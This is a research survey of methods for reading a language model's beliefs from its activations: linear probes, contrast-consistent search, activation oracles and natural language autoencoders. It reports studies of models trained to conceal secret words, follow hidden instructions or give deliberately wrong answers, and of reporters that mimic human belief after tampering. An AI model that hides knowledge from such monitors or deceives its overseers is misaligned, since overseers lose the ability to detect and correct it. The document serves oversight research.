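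Researchers can measure concealment when they plant the secret themselves, but methods that uncover planted secrets may not work on failures that arise on their own. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified faulty programs from a model trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on faulty programs that RLHF had made more convincing.

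## Reading beliefs from activations, and whose beliefs they are

The detector that Wen and colleagues tried on those programs was a probe, a small classifier whose input is a network's activations. The usual kind is linear. For a text x, it computes

p(x) = σ(w · φ(x) + b)

where φ(x) is the list of activations at one layer when the network reads x, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1. Researchers run the network on statements they have labelled true or false, and adjust w and b until the probe matches the labels. The network itself stays the same.

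Training a linear probe on a network's activations is the baseline strategy with a very small reporter. The probe is too simple to work out what a person would conclude from a video. But it can still act as a human simulator if the network already represents what people believe, as a language model trained on human writing very probably does.

Suppose one direction in the activations carries +1 if the diamond is in the vault and −1 if it is not. A perpendicular direction encodes whether a person would think the diamond is there, in the same way but with twice the strength. The two signals agree in every training case, so the probe could use either. The standard penalty on large weights makes it use both, in proportion to the squares of their strengths, so four fifths of its score comes from the human belief. If the diamond is gone but a photograph of it covers the camera lens, the score is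 −1/5 + 4/5 = 3/5, and the probe reports that the diamond is safe. Adding more labelled cases in which the signals agree would not change these proportions.

### A search without labels

One response is to train a probe without human labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search to avoid learning the errors in people's labels and ratings. The method looks for a feature of the activations that has the logical properties of truth, such as taking opposite values for a statement and its negation.

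The method turns each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The two texts differ in their last word and in which one is true. To remove the effect of the last word, the researchers subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. They then train a linear probe to minimise the average over all questions of

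L = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term penalises the probe when its probabilities for a statement and its negation do not add up to 1. A probe could satisfy this term by always outputting 0.5, so the other term penalises low confidence. If the probe assigns 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while assigning 0.5 to both gives a loss of 0.25. The loss does not determine which side of the probe means "true", so for their tests the researchers chose whichever side gave the higher accuracy.

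On ten datasets, the method answered 71.2% of questions correctly, averaged over five models. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. In another test, the researchers began the prompt with a series of wrong answers to induce more of them. The accuracy of the model UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that the method did not simply copy the model's output, although the misleading prompt had little effect on most of the other models.

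### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinion

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the loss fits far more than truth. Take any rule h that assigns each question a 0 or a 1, such as whether it has an even number of letters. A probe with p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h has a loss of

[h − h]² + min{h, 1 − h}² = 0

which is the lowest possible. "What a person would believe after seeing the video" is also such a rule. The proof shows only that these probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to express a given rule, and training may not find it, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

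One experiment used film reviews, which a probe had to classify as positive or negative. Each prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Contrast-consistent search classified the reviews well without these words, but adding them reduced its accuracy to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the trained probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. Two standard methods that look for the largest differences in the activations also picked out the words.

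The researchers then replaced the random words with the opinion of a character, Alice. The prompt described her as an expert whom everyone copies and stated whether she thought the review was positive. Probes trained without labels now predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the actual sentiment poorly. In a subtler version, the probe had to identify the topic of a text. In the prompt's examples, Alice answered correctly except on texts about companies, because she disliked capitalism. She gave no opinion on the text the probe had to classify. Almost half of the probes trained with contrast-consistent search still gave Alice's wrong answer on texts about companies. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting weights.

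The Alice tests resemble the human simulator problem, but they do not quite prove that the probes read a representation of Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that when the prompt states Alice's opinion, a probe could get the same result by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice. The tests do show that consistency cannot pick out the truth when something else is more prominent. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to remain a problem for methods with more consistency conditions, because a capable model can represent the beliefs of many people and groups, and those beliefs may be consistent too.

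Probes trained on correct labels did well in all these experiments. Correct labels could rule out a probe that tracked Alice's stated opinion, because that opinion was random and so wrong about half the time. But nobody can supply correct labels for tampering that fools everyone.

### Alice, Bob and a planted mistake

To test probes on a model whose answers are wrong, researchers can train the model to make mistakes. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets. They trained the models to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a particular kind of mistake if it contained "Bob". In the addition dataset, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 12 + 34 = 56 and rejects 12 + 34 = 46.

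The main test imitates a situation where people can check only easy cases. The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice's name in the prompt and her correct labels. They then applied the probes to the hardest quarter, with Bob's name in the prompt, where the model itself usually gave Bob's answer. They scored each probe by the chance that it rated a random true example above a random false one, and calculated the share of the performance gap it recovered, much as in the weak-to-strong experiments. The gap ran from 0.53, the score of a probe trained to give Bob's answers, to 0.87, the score of a probe trained on the truth in Alice's contexts. The best method scored 0.79 and recovered 75% of the gap. It recovered 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training ones.

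These good results depended on the layer. A probe trained on Alice's answers could learn either "the correct answer" or "what the model will output", since the two are the same whenever Alice's name appears. When Bob's name appeared, probes on middle layers usually still gave the correct answer, but probes on later layers sometimes made Bob's mistakes, as the model did. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer that was almost as informative as the best one on the training distribution.

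Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the gap when the researchers trained it on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when they trained it on all the questions, including Bob's. Here, adding questions nobody can label made it worse, although learning from such questions was supposed to be its main advantage. It was also sensitive to wording. For one model, varying the format of the prompts reduced its score from 67% to about zero, while the best supervised method fell only from 87% to 83%.

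Mallen and colleagues also built an anomaly detector that learned what the probes' outputs normally look like on Alice's easy questions. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with a score of up to 0.95. The detector performed worse on datasets where the model had barely learned to answer differently for Bob, which suggests it was responding to more than the name.

Training a model to make a mistake is an imperfect substitute for studying a reporter that has learned human judgement on its own. Bob's name signals the mistake, and Bob's rules are simple, whereas a person's beliefs about a vault depend on everything else they believe. The researchers also trained the same model to answer correctly in Alice's contexts, which may have made the truth unusually easy to find.

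The labels make a bigger difference. Alice and Bob disagree about many ordinary questions, so Alice's labels rule out Bob's way of answering, whereas in the SmartVault the truth and the human judgement agree on every training case. The experiment shows that a probe can keep tracking the truth when the model's output no longer does. It does not test whether a probe would track the truth rather than a human belief that fitted all its labels equally well. The measurement-tampering datasets are closer to the SmartVault in this respect, because the measurements and the facts agree on all the trusted cases.

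### Readers that answer in words

A probe answers only the question it was trained to answer. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, trained a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer any question about them in ordinary language. Such a model is much closer than a probe to the reporter that Christiano and colleagues imagined.

The reader, or "decoder", starts as a copy of the model it reads. To make training data, the researchers put an instruction before a user's message. For example, they told the model to behave like a pirate before asking about the colour of the sky. They recorded the model's activations and trained the decoder to answer questions from them, such as how the assistant would speak. Another language model wrote the dataset's 16,732 examples. The decoder could answer by simply recovering the words of the instruction, so the researchers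 sometimes gave it only the activations from the user's message, which retain some trace of the instruction.

The decoder was on average 32.2 percentage points more accurate than linear probes at answering questions about named subjects, such as which sport an athlete plays. In another test, the model had a hidden instruction to play a famous scientist. The decoder received only the activations from the user's messages, but it identified the scientist 18.7 percentage points more often than GPT-4, which received the whole conversation. Pan and colleagues warn that the decoder may learn to invent answers, and that people and models may interpret activations differently. The second problem is ontology mismatch, and more data of the same kind would not fix it.

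In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such readers on about a million examples of three kinds. They reused the questions about hidden instructions, turned seven classification datasets into yes-or-no questions, and had the oracle predict up to 20 words before or after the point where they recorded the activations. This last task needs no labels, so it can use any text.

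They tested the oracles on the secret-keeping models from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. Some of these models gave clues to a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. For models that secretly followed an encoded instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracles had trained only on the original models, which had no secrets. Overall, they matched or beat the best other method on three of four tasks.

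The oracles recovered much less in a test on invented people. After a model had learned facts such as Maria Silva's favourite food, the researchers gave it only the sentence "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle about the food. Oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% without training. The models could answer more than 80% of such questions when asked directly. The oracles also often answered when they had little evidence, because nobody had trained them to express uncertainty.

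Part of the training also shares the labelled probe's weakness. The classification questions include whether a statement is true, and the answers come from existing datasets. If the people who made those datasets were mistaken, an oracle could learn their mistakes.

### Reading the state or guessing from the text

The main worry about these readers is text inversion, in which an oracle uses the activations to reconstruct the text the model has just read, then answers from that text as any capable language model would. A human simulator that recovers the video from the predictor's state works in much the same way. Both can do well without using anything the model has inferred.

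*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) describes a direct control. The researchers train a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, then have an ordinary language model answer the question from the reconstruction. If this works as well as the reader, the reader's success is no evidence that it conveys anything beyond the text. Karvonen and colleagues chose the test on invented people to address the same problem, because Maria Silva's favourite food is not in the input.

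Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, ran harder controls, mostly on a 32-billion-parameter model. They gave the model maths problems that were either complete or lacked a necessary fact, and found 54 short phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that occurred in its reasoning in both conditions. When asked whether information was missing, the oracle gave the same answer in both conditions for 53 of the 54 phrases.

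They also studied when a model stops and reconsiders its reasoning. About 10% of the oracle's explanations were correct and specific, and about 5% remained after excluding those that a language model could have given from the preceding text alone. The researchers then edited the earlier reasoning so that the model would reconsider for a different reason, but left the words at the test point unchanged. In one case, they replaced an algebraic check of 17 × 23 with a check of the last digit. The oracle's explanation correctly changed to mention digits, but "units digit" appeared in the text just before the test point. Whenever the explanation changed correctly, it repeated a nearby keyword.

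Another control is to remove the activations. Some Chinese models withhold facts about politically sensitive events. An oracle built from such a model can describe those facts, but it learned them from the same training data as the model, and on some prompts it revealed more without activations than with them. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version, lists this use of the oracle's own knowledge as a separate problem from text inversion.

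One result does suggest that the oracle reads the activations. The researchers added a "pirate" direction to the model's activations, weakly enough that its text hardly changed. A language model that read the text did not detect the change, but the oracle did. This shows that an oracle can respond to a state that is not visible in the text, at least when researchers have put it there.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, argue that some of the poor results came from the scoring. Their oracles tended to answer "No" to everything, so the answers hid useful information that was present in the probabilities. On a test for whether a user's opinion had influenced the model, the original oracle's answers were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. But when the researchers ranked cases by how strongly the oracle leaned towards "Yes", a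 true case ranked above a false one 83% of the time.

Bauer and colleagues also tried to make text inversion less useful during training. A language model splits a piece of written reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the activations recorded there. Replacing the earlier questions with these raised the oracle's score on a new set of tests from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance, and further changes raised it to 0.435. They call the gain in capability marginal, though the answers became noticeably less vague.

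To reduce invented answers, they suggest asking the same question ten times and keeping the answer only if at least eight replies agree. On the secret-word test, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases passed. Checking for agreement filters out random guesses well, but it would not remove a human simulator's answers, because the simulator could report that the diamond is safe all ten times.

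### Descriptions that must rebuild the activations

A question can itself prompt a guess. If somebody asks an oracle whether a model represents the user as Russian, the oracle can find "yes" plausible without reading anything. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the question. In their system, one model, V, describes an activation in words, and another, R, tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training minimises the average of

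‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where h is the original activation. The idea resembles the contest proposals that rewarded a reporter when a second model could use its answers, and it has the same weakness, that the two models could develop a private code. The researchers found little sign of one. Paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French or shuffling their points made the reconstructions only slightly worse.

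They also tested whether editing a description could change the model's behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, the description of its activations at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, rebuilt the activation from the edited text and pushed the model's state in the corresponding direction. About half the time, the model no longer ended the verse with "rabbit".

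Checking a description of a belief is harder, because nobody can observe the belief. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied whether Claude represents that it is being tested. They changed things that should affect this belief, for example by rewriting test prompts to look more like ordinary requests. Across eleven sets of tests, the rewriting never made the descriptions mention testing more often, and it frequently made them mention it less. This is reasonable evidence that the descriptions track something like the belief, although the researchers do not claim that how often they mention testing measures the belief's strength. A similar check on a reporter would change whether the diamond is in the vault while keeping everything a person could see the same.

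The descriptions also contain many false details, such as quotations that are not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend trusting general themes more than details, and trusting claims more when they recur at several points.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives a stronger reason for caution, because it shows that descriptions can be good enough to rebuild an activation without being true. Before the main training, V and R learn from Claude's guesses about what a model might represent when it reads a passage. When researchers asked Claude for false guesses instead, the resulting system explained 68% of the variation in the activations, compared with 70% for the normal one, yet a judge rated 99.3% of its claims as implausible. Only 7.6% of the normal system's claims were plausible, down from 21% before the main training. The accuracy of the descriptions therefore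 depends heavily on the initial guesses. These systems read a small model and trained on less data than Anthropic's, so the figures may not carry over to larger ones.

### A reader that learns what to leave out

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, tested whether a reader improves with practice on the particular model it has to audit. They trained models to give clues to one of five secret words without saying it, then trained an oracle on each model's activations.

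| Which model the oracle trained on | How often it named the secret word |
|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% |
| A model with a different secret word | 71% |
| A model with the same secret word | 35% |

These figures are for models trained only on the clue-giving game. When the researchers instead trained models to refuse questions about the secret, all the oracles did worse and their results differed less.

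One possible explanation is that the oracle learns to ignore a concept present in every training case, because that concept does not help it distinguish between answers. This could be a serious problem for a reporter. If a predictor's activations always contain a concept that people never ask about, training on that predictor might make the reporter less likely to mention it. An oracle trained on a clean copy of the model avoids the problem, but developers may not have one if the unwanted behaviour arose early in training.

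Bersia and Gaintseva could still recover the secret word from the oracle's own activations with a linear probe, even when the oracle failed to report it.
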